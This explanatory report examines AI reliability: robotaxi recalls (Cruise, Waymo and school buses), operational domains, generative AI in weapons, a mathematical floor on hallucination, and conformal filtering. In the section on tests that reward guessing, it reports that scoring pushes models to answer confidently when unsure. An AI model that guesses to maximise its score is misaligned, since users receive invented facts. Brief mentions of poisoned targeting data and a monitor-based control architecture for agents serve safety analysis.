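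Cruise gave a different account of the fault, saying that its software had recognised a bus that could bend and had predicted that the rear section would follow the front section's projected path. The front was by then out of sight, and the car reacted to that prediction instead of to the rear section directly ahead, so it braked too late. Cruise filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, for the software in 300 cars.

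One collision cannot show that errors cluster, but in the recall the fault was tied to one class of vehicle. An articulated bus on a San Francisco street was also well within the conditions in which Cruise's cars were allowed to drive.

### Waymo and the school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing the road. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Waymo's vehicles behave around these buses. Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on 10 December.

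Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September 2025 the company widely deployed a software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. It updated the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

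CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen violations in Austin, Texas, by late January 2026, including at least four after the update. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine since May 2025. The Atlanta count starts before the software release that Waymo blamed, so it may include violations that the release did not cause.

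*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2026) describes an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January, in clear, dry weather. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

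In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's filing, which says that "a majority" of the incidents in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. The total number of incidents is not public. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, and NHTSA has not reached a finding.

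None of this lowered Waymo's safety figures, because they count crashes and no car hit anyone. If each of the 24 violations in Austin had injured someone, the reduction in crashes causing any injury would have fallen only from 82% to about 80%. If all 24 had caused serious injuries, the reduction in serious-injury crashes would have fallen much further, from 95% to a little over 50%.

Waymo has said its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and do better around school buses than human drivers. It pointed out that Austin had recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. Neither count gives a violation rate, because nobody has published how many stopped buses either group met. Waymo could settle the matter fairly quickly. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 stopped buses without a violation would support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000, provided the company did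 not change the software during that period.

Restricting the ODD could have contained the problem without a repair. J3016 lists time of day as one possible restriction, and the Austin school district asked Waymo not to drive around schools while pupils were arriving and leaving. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that Waymo refused. The written limits therefore did not change, and a monitor that compared the weather, the street and the hour with those limits would not have flagged any of the violations.

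### The written domain and the learned one

Both cases fit Ryan and McDermid's objection that the limits people write down are not the limits a network has learned. Someone writing an ODD would include buses, but would be unlikely to list articulated buses with the front half hidden. Their own example is a 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test vehicle killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The vehicle's software kept changing its classification of her and losing track of her path, though anyone writing an ODD would include both pedestrians and bicycles. Ryan and McDermid expect that longer lists and more training data would fill only some of the gaps, and might make engineers too confident.

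Under the proposal, engineers would test the trained model to find its real limits and translate the results into terms a safety analysis can use, such as a kind of object or lighting. For each gap, they would first look for protection elsewhere in the vehicle. They would retrain the model only if the gap was dangerous and nothing else covered it, because retraining can shift the model's limits and open new gaps. They would also build detectors for the gaps that remained.

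Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible this is. A gap in the model's internal numbers may not correspond to anything a sensor can measure. Engineers would also have to decide whether a car may leave its real domain for a fraction of a second, and repeat much of the work after each substantial update. Waymo's recall supports that last concern, since a single release changed how the cars behaved around school buses while the written conditions stayed the same. The recall also suggests that probing one network would not be enough. The fault arose when new predictions interacted with an existing rule about blocking buses, so engineers would have had to probe the whole system to find it.

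Khlaaf's proposal to write ODDs for AI systems in general dates from March 2023, although it appeared on a preprint server in June 2026, so it does not respond to this objection. It has five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where harm can arise, legally protected characteristics such as race, and the assets at stake. An assessor works through combinations of these and records the hazards. For example, under health, end users, training data and race, the assessor might record that a skin-cancer classifier could miss tumours on darker skin because its training images included too few of them.

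Such a search can find groups on which errors are likely to concentrate, but only if a person can name them, so it misses the unnamed weaknesses that concern Ryan and McDermid. Khlaaf concedes much of this. She writes that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, and she leaves the likelihood of each hazard outside her method's scope.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* proposes limiting both the conditions in which a language-model agent may act and what it may do within them. A monitor sets the agent's degree of autonomy, the tools it may use and how far it may go before the next check. Three layers of safeguards check the plan, the surroundings and the execution respectively. If each layer keeps its guarantee with probability 0.99, the chance that all three do is at least 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97, even if their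 failures are linked.

Someone still has to establish the 0.99 figure, which the paper lists as an open problem because an agent's successive steps are not independent tests. The same objection applies to the approved conditions, since people write those too. It is weaker against the limits on tools and distance, which reduce the damage from an error wherever it occurs.

### Cummings's argument about weapons

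In a 2025 paper, Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, draws on the record of self-driving cars to argue for a ban on generative AI that controls or guides any weapon, whether on board or remotely. The ban would last until researchers can reliably predict hallucinations and developers have real-world test facilities. She applies the same reasoning to every system that could injure or kill people.

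Cummings begins with how learned systems cope with uncertainty. Her main example is a second Cruise accident, in October 2023, which she describes more fully in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026). She writes that a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The car then moved to the kerb with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Its cameras had detected her and its motion sensors had registered the impact, but the software no longer represented her as present. A human driver would probably have stayed put.

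War involves more uncertainty than traffic. During the 1991 Gulf War, American forces bombed an Iraqi plant labelled in English as a baby milk factory. They called the sign a ruse and the plant a biological weapons factory, and people still dispute whether it was a legitimate target. Cummings argues that such a decision takes expert judgement, but current drones are reliable only at following rules and at basic skills such as stable flight. Generative AI would add invented information to an already uncertain situation.

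Robotaxi companies employ remote staff to help when a car cannot resolve a situation. Weapons often move too fast for this kind of help, and Cummings expects supervisors who face many false reports under time pressure to start accepting the machine's recommendations without question. The remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin shows that human oversight can fail even when the car is standing still.

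### Checking the premises

Many of her figures for generative AI describe old models. She cites studies in which GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, planned successfully in about 12% of attempts and found correct routes in 10.3%, or 14.7% with a technique for visualising the map. Her hallucination rates include 28.6% for GPT-4 in scientific writing. Developers have replaced GPT-4 several times, so these numbers cannot show what a current model would do. She also quotes more recent hallucination rates of 33% to 79% for OpenAI models, but these come from short factual questions answered from memory, which are a poor proxy for a weapon's task. Her 2026 paper attributes an accuracy of at most 53% in spatial reasoning to GPT-4, but in the 2025 paper that figure is for image generators.

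The 2025 paper also states that neural networks are non-deterministic, so that the same input gives a different output on every run. This is wrong as a general claim. A trained network is a fixed calculation that gives the same result when the same input is multiplied by the same weights in the same order. A language model's output varies mainly because operators have the software choose each next piece of text at random, in proportion to its estimated probability, and they can turn that off. Small differences remain because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and busy servers may change the order. Operators can prevent this too, but doing so usually slows the model down.

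The error undermines her chart of AI risks, which uses the degree of non-determinism as one of its two axes. It does not undermine her main argument, because a deterministic model can still repeat the same false statement every time, and may produce a different one if the question changes slightly. The case for the moratorium depends on whether anyone can predict which inputs will cause errors, and researchers are still working on methods for that.

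Some of the driving evidence is weaker than it looks. Cummings reports that possible false detections caused 50% of self-driving crashes in California in 2023, and missed detections caused 10%. She believes that in the first group the car braked for an obstacle that did not exist and was hit from behind, but a rear-end collision does not by itself show why the car in front braked. In the 2025 paper, however, false detections caused only twice as many crashes as missed detections.

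She compares the 50% with a share of about 30% for human drivers, but a larger share need not mean a higher rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that the share of one crash type changes when the others become rarer. In Waymo's figures, front-to-rear collisions make up about 48% of its injury crashes, against 17% for human drivers, but Waymo's cars had 88 of these collisions where human drivers would have had about 169.

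Cummings also rejects any claim that AI drives better than people, because all the companies depend on remote staff. The crash figures do measure the software and the staff together. This matters little to passengers, who are served by both, but it matters a great deal when applying the figures to a weapon that must act before remote staff could help.

This difference supports her conclusion better than the old test scores. Waymo achieved its record in cities it had mapped and conditions it chose, with cars that can usually stop when the software is uncertain. An enemy will try to create conditions that a weapon's designers did not expect. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, warns that targeting software trained for one environment can give confident wrong answers in another, and that operators cannot consistently recognise these failures in time. It adds that opponents can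 corrupt the training data or feed the sensors misleading signals.

### Testing instead of a ban

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, took a more favourable view. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* concludes that forces can use autonomous weapons lawfully if the weapons are properly designed and tested and a human commander or operator authorises their use. It argues that more accurate target recognition could reduce mistaken attacks and so civilian deaths. The commission finished its work in 2021, before language models came into wide use, so its conclusions are about AI-enabled weapons in general and offer little evidence about weapons that use generative models.

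In February 2026, Cummings argued for strict testing and governance of AI in weapons "rather than outright bans". She still calls generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons, but the remedy she proposes has changed. Her practical reasons are that the same AI can run a household device, plan an airliner's route or guide a weapon, and that some countries have never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The first reason is a stronger argument against banning the technology than against banning its use in weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans the use of chlorine as a weapon but allows the chemical industry to produce it.

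Her stronger reason is that developers cannot find all the failures in simulation. According to Cummings, the industry had not anticipated the two largest groups of self-driving crashes before the cars were on public roads. The public therefore bore the risk of the trial, and in her 2025 paper she rejects testing weapons on the same terms. She wants governments and companies to share the cost of physical test ranges instead, where developers can test systems in difficult but controlled conditions.

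Waymo's fleet had already driven more than 96 million miles when one software release introduced the fault behind the school-bus recall. A weapon that passed its trials would need new ones after every substantial change, and the testers would have to anticipate the specific situations in which a new fault could appear.

In early 2026 the US defence department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power such weapons, though his statement gave no failure rate for any military task. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for defence, and offered to work with the department on reliability. The department said that it did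 not want weapons that operate without human involvement, and objected to a supplier setting limits on lawful uses.

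## Rare facts: a mathematical floor under the hallucination rate

For one kind of error, mathematicians can calculate a minimum rate from the training data alone, without running the model. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a language model that predicts text well must generate certain kinds of false statement, even if everything in its training data is true.

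The theorem applies to a base model, which is a language model that has only learned to predict ordinary text (pretraining). Developers then train it further to answer questions helpfully and avoid falsehoods (post-training). The theorem also covers only arbitrary facts, meaning facts that can't be worked out from a rule. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic and apply them to numbers it has never seen, but no rule determines what a private person had for lunch last Tuesday, so a model that never saw a report of the lunch can only guess.

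### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to the statements a model generates. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a probability of one in a million each also have an average frequency of one in a million in real text, and if the same holds at every other probability. Some of these statements may be false and never occur in real text, as long as the average is right. Miscalibration is the total probability, between 0 and 1, that one would have to move to make the model calibrated.

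Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, because if the model gave a group of statements too little total probability, raising it would improve the model's predictions. People usually use "calibration" to mean a different property, that answers given with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. A product can have that second property and still decline to guess.

### Counting what the data left out

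The minimum hallucination rate depends on how much the training data left out. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate that amount in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

Suppose that 5,000 of 10,000 randomly drawn lunch reports each describe a lunch that no other report mentions. A report picked at random from the 10,000 then has a 50% chance of describing a lunch that is missing from the other 9,999. A fresh report from the same source is in the same position as the picked one, so it also has about a 50% chance of describing a new lunch.

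Let p(y) be the probability that a random report describes fact y. Among n reports, the expected share whose fact appears only once is the sum of p(y) × (1 − p(y))ⁿ⁻¹ over all facts y. This sum is also the probability that a new report describes a fact missing from n − 1 earlier ones.

The share used in the theorem is the proportion of reports, not of distinct facts, that involve a fact appearing only once. If 100 reports cover 20 facts that appear once each and 8 facts that appear ten times each, the share is 20%, although 71% of the distinct facts appear only once.

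### The bound and its proof

Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

hallucination rate ≥ M − c − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M | The share of training documents whose fact appears in no other document |
| c | The model's miscalibration |
| 3e⁻ˢ/δ | An allowance for true statements among the unseen ones; e⁻ˢ is the maximum ratio of true to false statements of this kind |
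| √(6 ln(6/δ)/n) | Sampling error in the estimate of what is missing, about 0.006 for n = 1 million documents and δ = 0.01 |

The bound assumes that documents are drawn independently, that each contains at most one fact and no errors, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the data. Kalai and Vempala also prove versions that relax the last assumption.

The proof starts from Good's estimate that unseen facts will make up a share of about M of future text. A calibrated model must therefore give unseen statements about that much probability in total. But the model has no way to distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and for something like lunches, with many possible people, dates, foods and places, the false statements vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of that probability therefore falls on false statements. In the example above, about half of the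 lunches the model described would be invented.

The floor cannot be much higher in general, because Kalai and Vempala construct a calibrated model whose hallucination rate is at most M. The model memorises the training facts and, with probability M, picks an unseen statement at random. A model that only repeated its training data would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated because it would assign no probability to anything new.

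The third term makes this bound useless for some ordinary questions. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so at δ = 0.01 the term is 300/364, or 0.82. Even if half of the documents gave a person's birthday that appeared in no other document, the bound would be below zero.

### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a stronger result by comparing two tasks, generating a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a judging test in which half the statements come from error-free training text and half are errors picked at random. Let V be the number of valid statements and E the number of possible errors. A language model can take this test by accepting every statement that it would generate with a probability above 1/E. Then:

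generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − c

Here c measures miscalibration only at the threshold 1/E. The model can make two kinds of mistake in the test, and each implies errors in what it generates:

- It may accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates this one with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as much.
- It may reject valid statements. Suppose these make up a share v of real text, and so v/2 of the test. A calibrated model gives the statements below the threshold a total probability of v, as real text does. The valid ones can take up at most V/E of this, since each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest goes to errors.

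For birthdays missing from the training data, the model can do no better than chance in the judging test. If these birthdays make up 20% of the questions, the model misjudges about 10% of the test, and its generation error is at least about 20%.

The inequality also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". Language models process text in chunks of several letters, so they are poorly suited to counting individual letters.

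### The floor in a single field

A base model that always answers has to guess when the answer was missing from its training data. If the answers to 20% of birthday questions were missing, it gets about 19.9% of all the questions wrong, because a guessed date is right about once in 365 tries. If 1% were missing, it gets about 1% wrong. The theorem does not depend on the model always answering, because a calibrated base model declines only as often as its training text does.

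The proven floor is somewhat lower than the once-seen share. The version published in *Nature* in April, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), subtracts 2/364 for birthdays and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for chance variation, where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, these corrections total about 2 percentage points. A once-seen share of 20% then guarantees an error rate of at least about 18%, less any miscalibration, while a share of 1% doesn't guarantee any minimum error rate.

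These rates also assume that users ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. People may ask a research tool about obscure subjects far more often than that, and a base model would then make more errors than the once-seen share suggests.

A field can still be unsafe when almost none of its facts appear only once in the training data. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, and these appear many times. But models have often invented citations, even though most books and articles also appear more than once, on publishers' pages, in CVs and in other works' references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store all these works accurately.

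### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could remove many of these errors by teaching models to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so a model that guesses will, on average, outscore one that abstains. Only one of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even that one might give more credit to an answer containing invented facts.

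They illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is better on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini was still unreliable despite abstaining, because 57% of the answers it gave were wrong.

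Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − L × (1 − p) on average. This is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L), so with a penalty of 3 points the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a consistency check in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the check lowered the accuracy of all four models (GPT-5 fell from 49% to 42%), so a developer chasing a high score would leave it out. With a stated penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the check raised all four scores, and GPT-5's went from 0.18 to 0.30. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model scored below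 zero without the check, which is worse than never answering.

The experiment shows that the new scoring would reward a more cautious system. It did not test whether models would hallucinate less if developers trained them for such scores. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a penalty when they ask something.

Instructions can affect the error rate as much as the choice of model does. Telling GPT-5-mini to make its best guess because errors carried no penalty raised its share of wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. An error rate measured under one set of instructions may therefore be of little use under another.

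### Abstention, retrieval and tools

A deployed product can have an error rate below its base model's floor because post-training makes it less calibrated in the theorem's sense. Kalai and Vempala point to GPT-4, which was less well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after the post-training that reduced its hallucinations.

To abstain at the right moments, a model has to distinguish facts it has learned from facts it has not. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) tested models trained on invented biographies by asking them about people who were not in the training data. The models made up answers, but with less confidence than for people who were in the data, which suggests that software could detect some of these hallucinations.

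Retrieval changes the calculation more, because a system that searches a database before answering needs only one record of a fact, provided the search finds it. The relevant figure is then the share of questions whose answers are in neither the training data nor the database. Legal research tools search case collections because a model may have seen an obscure court ruling only once or never. Kalai and Vempala think a database is worthwhile even if it contains nothing beyond the training data. Tools such as calculators help with a different kind of error, since arithmetic follows rules and the floor does not apply to it.

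The theorem also does not apply when the model is given the source it has to report. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must misreport a document it has been given, because a checker could compare the output with the document and reject any mismatch. The floor therefore does not explain the sentences that Whisper added to transcripts or the errors in AI scribes' notes, and it sets no minimum rate for either.

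A product's hallucination rate can also be higher than the floor, because the theorem leaves out falsehoods in the training data, facts that have since changed, and facts that the model saw often but stored badly. Setting an upper limit requires checking the system's own output, for example by filtering out claims below a tested confidence threshold.

### Whether anyone can count the once-seen share

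*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes from the theorem that simple statistics of the training data can give an estimate of the hallucination rate if the model is sufficiently calibrated. But most developers of leading models do not publish their training data. Even with the data, someone would have to decide when two passages state the same fact. An obituary and a family website may give the same birthday in different words, and a single page may contain hundreds of facts. Measuring miscalibration is even harder. Kalai and Vempala define it in terms of meanings, which a model can express in countless ways, and they say it is computationally intractable to evaluate for many models.

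More data won't necessarily solve the problem. Many natural collections follow a power law, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. Kalai and Vempala note that in such collections, the share of items that appear only once often stays constant as the collection grows.

Experimenters avoid these difficulties by writing the training data themselves. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained simple models on statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. These models predict each item mainly from the one before it, so they can easily pair a film with the wrong director. Miao and Kearns varied how often facts were repeated, trained each model on 10,000 statements and had it generate 10,000 more. As the share of statements that appeared only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination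 rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

On that line, a once-seen share of 20% corresponds to a hallucination rate of about 10%, half the rate implied by the usual summary of the theorem. The result is compatible with the theorem because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the once-seen share. But it shows that the once-seen share alone is not enough to predict a model's hallucination rate.

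Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned larger models, of the type used in current products, on biographies. A lower share of facts seen only once in training again led to fewer hallucinations. They then deliberately made models overconfident about some facts by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% while preserving accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations tested. The finding is relevant to developers, who usually remove duplicates from training data, but nobody has shown that it holds for full-scale pretraining. The paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in February 2026, and its two named reviewers have the same initials and affiliations as Kalai and Vempala.

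### Is hallucination inevitable?

Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli made a broader claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), using the theory of computation. They define a hallucination as any difference between a model's answer and the correct answer, which is given by a fixed function. They number all possible models and all questions, then define the correct answers so that model 1 gets question 1 wrong, models 1 and 2 both get question 2 wrong, and so on. Model 50 is then wrong on question 50 and every later one. Every model therefore fails on infinitely many questions, whatever its design or training.

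The argument does not show how often a user would meet one of those questions. Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues replied in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) that infinitely many failures can have a tiny total probability. For example, a model might fail on all of the infinitely many questions longer than a million words, but hardly any user would ever ask one. Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of hallucination can be made as small as one likes with enough training data of sufficient quality.

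Both results can be true, and neither conflicts with Kalai and Vempala's. Their floor is the minimum error rate for a given amount of data, so it falls if more data leaves fewer facts unseen. But there may never be enough data about some facts, such as what a private person ate for lunch.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says that it does not know. This program never hallucinates, but it can't do most of what people want from a language model. Xu and colleagues would still count "I don't know" as an error wherever a correct answer exists, so part of the disagreement is about how to define hallucination.

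### The claim of a finite error catalogue

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about systems with a narrow job. In *The Architecture of Errors*, they accept that no finite list of fixes can cover every possible use of language models. But they argue that within one fixed deployment, such as reviewing one type of contract, errors fall into a small number of recurring kinds that engineers can deal with one by one.

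The paper's main assumption is that new kinds of error turn up more and more slowly. After T failures, engineers will have found at most A + σ ln T kinds, where A and σ are constants for that deployment. With the paper's cautious value of 1.85 for σ, finding five more kinds would take about 15 times as many failures. A second assumption is that the most common kinds account for most of the errors. If there are K kinds and engineers eliminate them one at a time, starting with the most common, about K¹⁻ʳ fixes will reduce the error rate at difficult steps to a fraction r of its original level.

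For K = 17, halving the error rate takes 5 fixes, a tenfold reduction takes 13, and a hundredfold reduction takes all 17. The catalogue therefore saves the most effort where moderate reliability is enough and the least in high-stakes work.

The data come from other researchers' error classifications. One, ErrorAtlas, sorts the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories. Another covers 304,865 errors in mathematical word problems. In a third, two error messages account for 86.35% of failures on a set of programming exercises. One of these messages, AssertionError, usually means only that the program ran and gave a wrong result, which has many possible causes. A short list of labels may therefore reflect how finely the researchers sorted the errors more than how many kinds exist.

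Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the slow growth a postulate, base σ on the final counts of existing classifications, and say that nobody has measured how well the labels match the underlying faults. None of the three classifications covers agents that work through long tasks. The catalogue also holds only while the inputs, users, sources, rules and acceptance criteria stay the same. The paper is a preprint, which does not require peer review, and five of its six authors describe themselves as independent researchers.

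Even a complete catalogue of error types would not identify which requests will go wrong. For example, "missing knowledge" could be one entry with one remedy, retrieval, and still cover millions of separate facts. Operators could test whether the number of error types is limited by sorting one deployment's failures in the order they occurred and plotting how many types had appeared so far. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, nobody had yet published such a plot for any classification of language-model errors.

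## Conformal filtering: an upper bound on error, and the groups it can miss

Facts that appear only once in the training data can set a minimum error rate for a base model, but people who rely on a finished product need a maximum. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, can provide one. It needs a set of past cases with known correct answers and a score for each case, but it doesn't need access to the training data or knowledge of how the model works.

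### Ranking a new case among old ones

Suppose a clinic uses software to predict how long each appointment will last. The staff record how many minutes the prediction was off for 99 appointments and sort these errors from smallest to largest. If the next appointment comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error. If that error is 12 minutes, the staff can add "give or take 12 minutes" to every prediction and expect the actual length to fall within that range 90% of the time.

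The argument holds even if the software predicts badly, because its margin will then be wider. It does require exchangeability, meaning that the 100 cases were equally likely to occur in any order. Cases drawn at random from one unchanging source meet this condition. The condition fails if the clinic hires a slower doctor after recording the 99 appointments.

When the answer is one of a fixed set of options, the method produces a list instead of a range. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) compares the list to a differential diagnosis, in which a doctor rules out the unlikely conditions and keeps the probable ones. But for free text, the list would have to contain every plausible wording of every plausible answer.

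### Deleting claims until an answer is safe

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, avoid the list by making answers less specific. Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. The answer "in Kentucky" is correct for any birthplace in the state, so it does the work of a long list of places. Removing details from an answer therefore makes it more likely to be right. The method has four steps:

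1. A language model splits each answer into separate claims.
2. Software scores each claim, for example by how often the model repeats it when asked the same question again.
3. People check the claims in the answers to n calibration prompts. For each prompt they find the safe cut-off, which is the lowest score at which one can draw the line so that this cut-off and every higher one leave only true claims.
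4. The operator sorts the n safe cut-offs from smallest to largest and picks the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error budget. The filter then deletes every claim in a new answer that scores below it.

Here is how step 3 works for an answer about the mathematician Ada Lovelace (the scores are illustrative):

| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| She was an English mathematician | 0.97 | Yes |
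| She was born in London in 1815 | 0.93 | Yes |
| She wrote notes on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine | 0.88 | Yes |
| She studied at Cambridge | 0.64 | No |
| She died in 1852 | 0.58 | Yes |
| She had four children | 0.31 | No |

Any cut-off above 0.64 leaves only true claims. It also removes the true claim about her death, which scored lower than a false one.

With 99 calibration prompts and an error budget of 10%, the position in step 4 is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The safe cut-off for a new answer is unknown, but by the ranking argument there is a 90% chance that it is no higher than the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration cut-offs. In that case, the filter leaves only true claims. If the 90th smallest were 0.80, the filter would keep only the first three claims in the Lovelace answer.

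Mohri and Hashimoto prove that the chance of an answer with no false claims is at least 1 − α, which is 90% in this example. If all the safe cut-offs differ and a stricter filter never makes a correct answer wrong, the chance is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or 91%. Both bounds apply to the average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. For one set of 99 prompts, the true chance typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

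With n checked prompts, the smallest usable error budget is 1/(n + 1). An operator who wants no more than one flawed answer in 10,000 therefore needs at least 9,999 checked prompts, so the method still requires extensive testing when errors must be rare.

The filter kept most of the claims in answers from the GPT-4 model of the time, and raised the share of answers without a false claim from 30% to 80% for short biographies, from 78% to 93% for factual questions and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems.

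The guarantee depends on what the checkers count as true, so a literal rule and a more lenient one would produce different cut-offs. An empty answer counts as correct, and the filter can only delete, so it cannot restore a symptom that an AI scribe left out.

### What 90% on average allows

The 90% is an average guarantee (statisticians call it "marginal"), so it can hide a group for which the filter works badly. Suppose nine-tenths of the prompts are ordinary and one-tenth are hard:

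| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Answers without a false claim | Flawed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 95% | 45 |
| Hard | 100 | 45% | 55 |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |

The filter meets its target exactly, yet users with hard prompts receive a flawed answer more than half the time.

This happens with real models too. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied Mohri and Hashimoto's filter to short biographies. The filtered answers were substantially less likely to be correct when the training data probably contained little about the person, which is when a base model has to guess most. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, found the same pattern in a simulation with ten levels of difficulty. With a single cut-off, failures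 exceeded the allowed error rate on hard prompts and fell below it on easy ones.

### Why no filter can guarantee every prompt

Ideally, the 90% guarantee would hold for each individual prompt. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain why this is impossible without further assumptions. They cite proofs by Vovk and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman about methods that predict a range for a number. If such a method's guarantee holds for every input, whatever the data are like, its ranges must be infinitely long on average. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar results for estimates of a mean or a median.

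The reason is that the exact input has almost certainly never occurred before. If an operator calibrates a filter on 1,000 prompts and a user then types a new one, the 1,000 results are compatible with the new answer being entirely right or entirely wrong. A filter that must be safe in both cases has to delete nearly everything, for this and every other new prompt. The proofs concern inputs on a continuous scale, where an exact value never recurs. Text prompts are not continuous, but long ones seldom recur word for word, so the difficulty is much the same in practice.

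This result does not apply if the operator assumes that similar inputs give similar outcomes. Cases near a new one then count as evidence about it, and with enough data the guarantee holds approximately for each input. The assumption is reasonable when the input is a pump's temperature but doubtful when it is a question to a language model.

### Guarantees for named groups

A group guarantee is a compromise that holds separately within each group the operator has named, such as questions about heart disease. The simplest way to get one is to calibrate a separate cut-off for each group, but this takes many more checked prompts, especially if some groups are rare.

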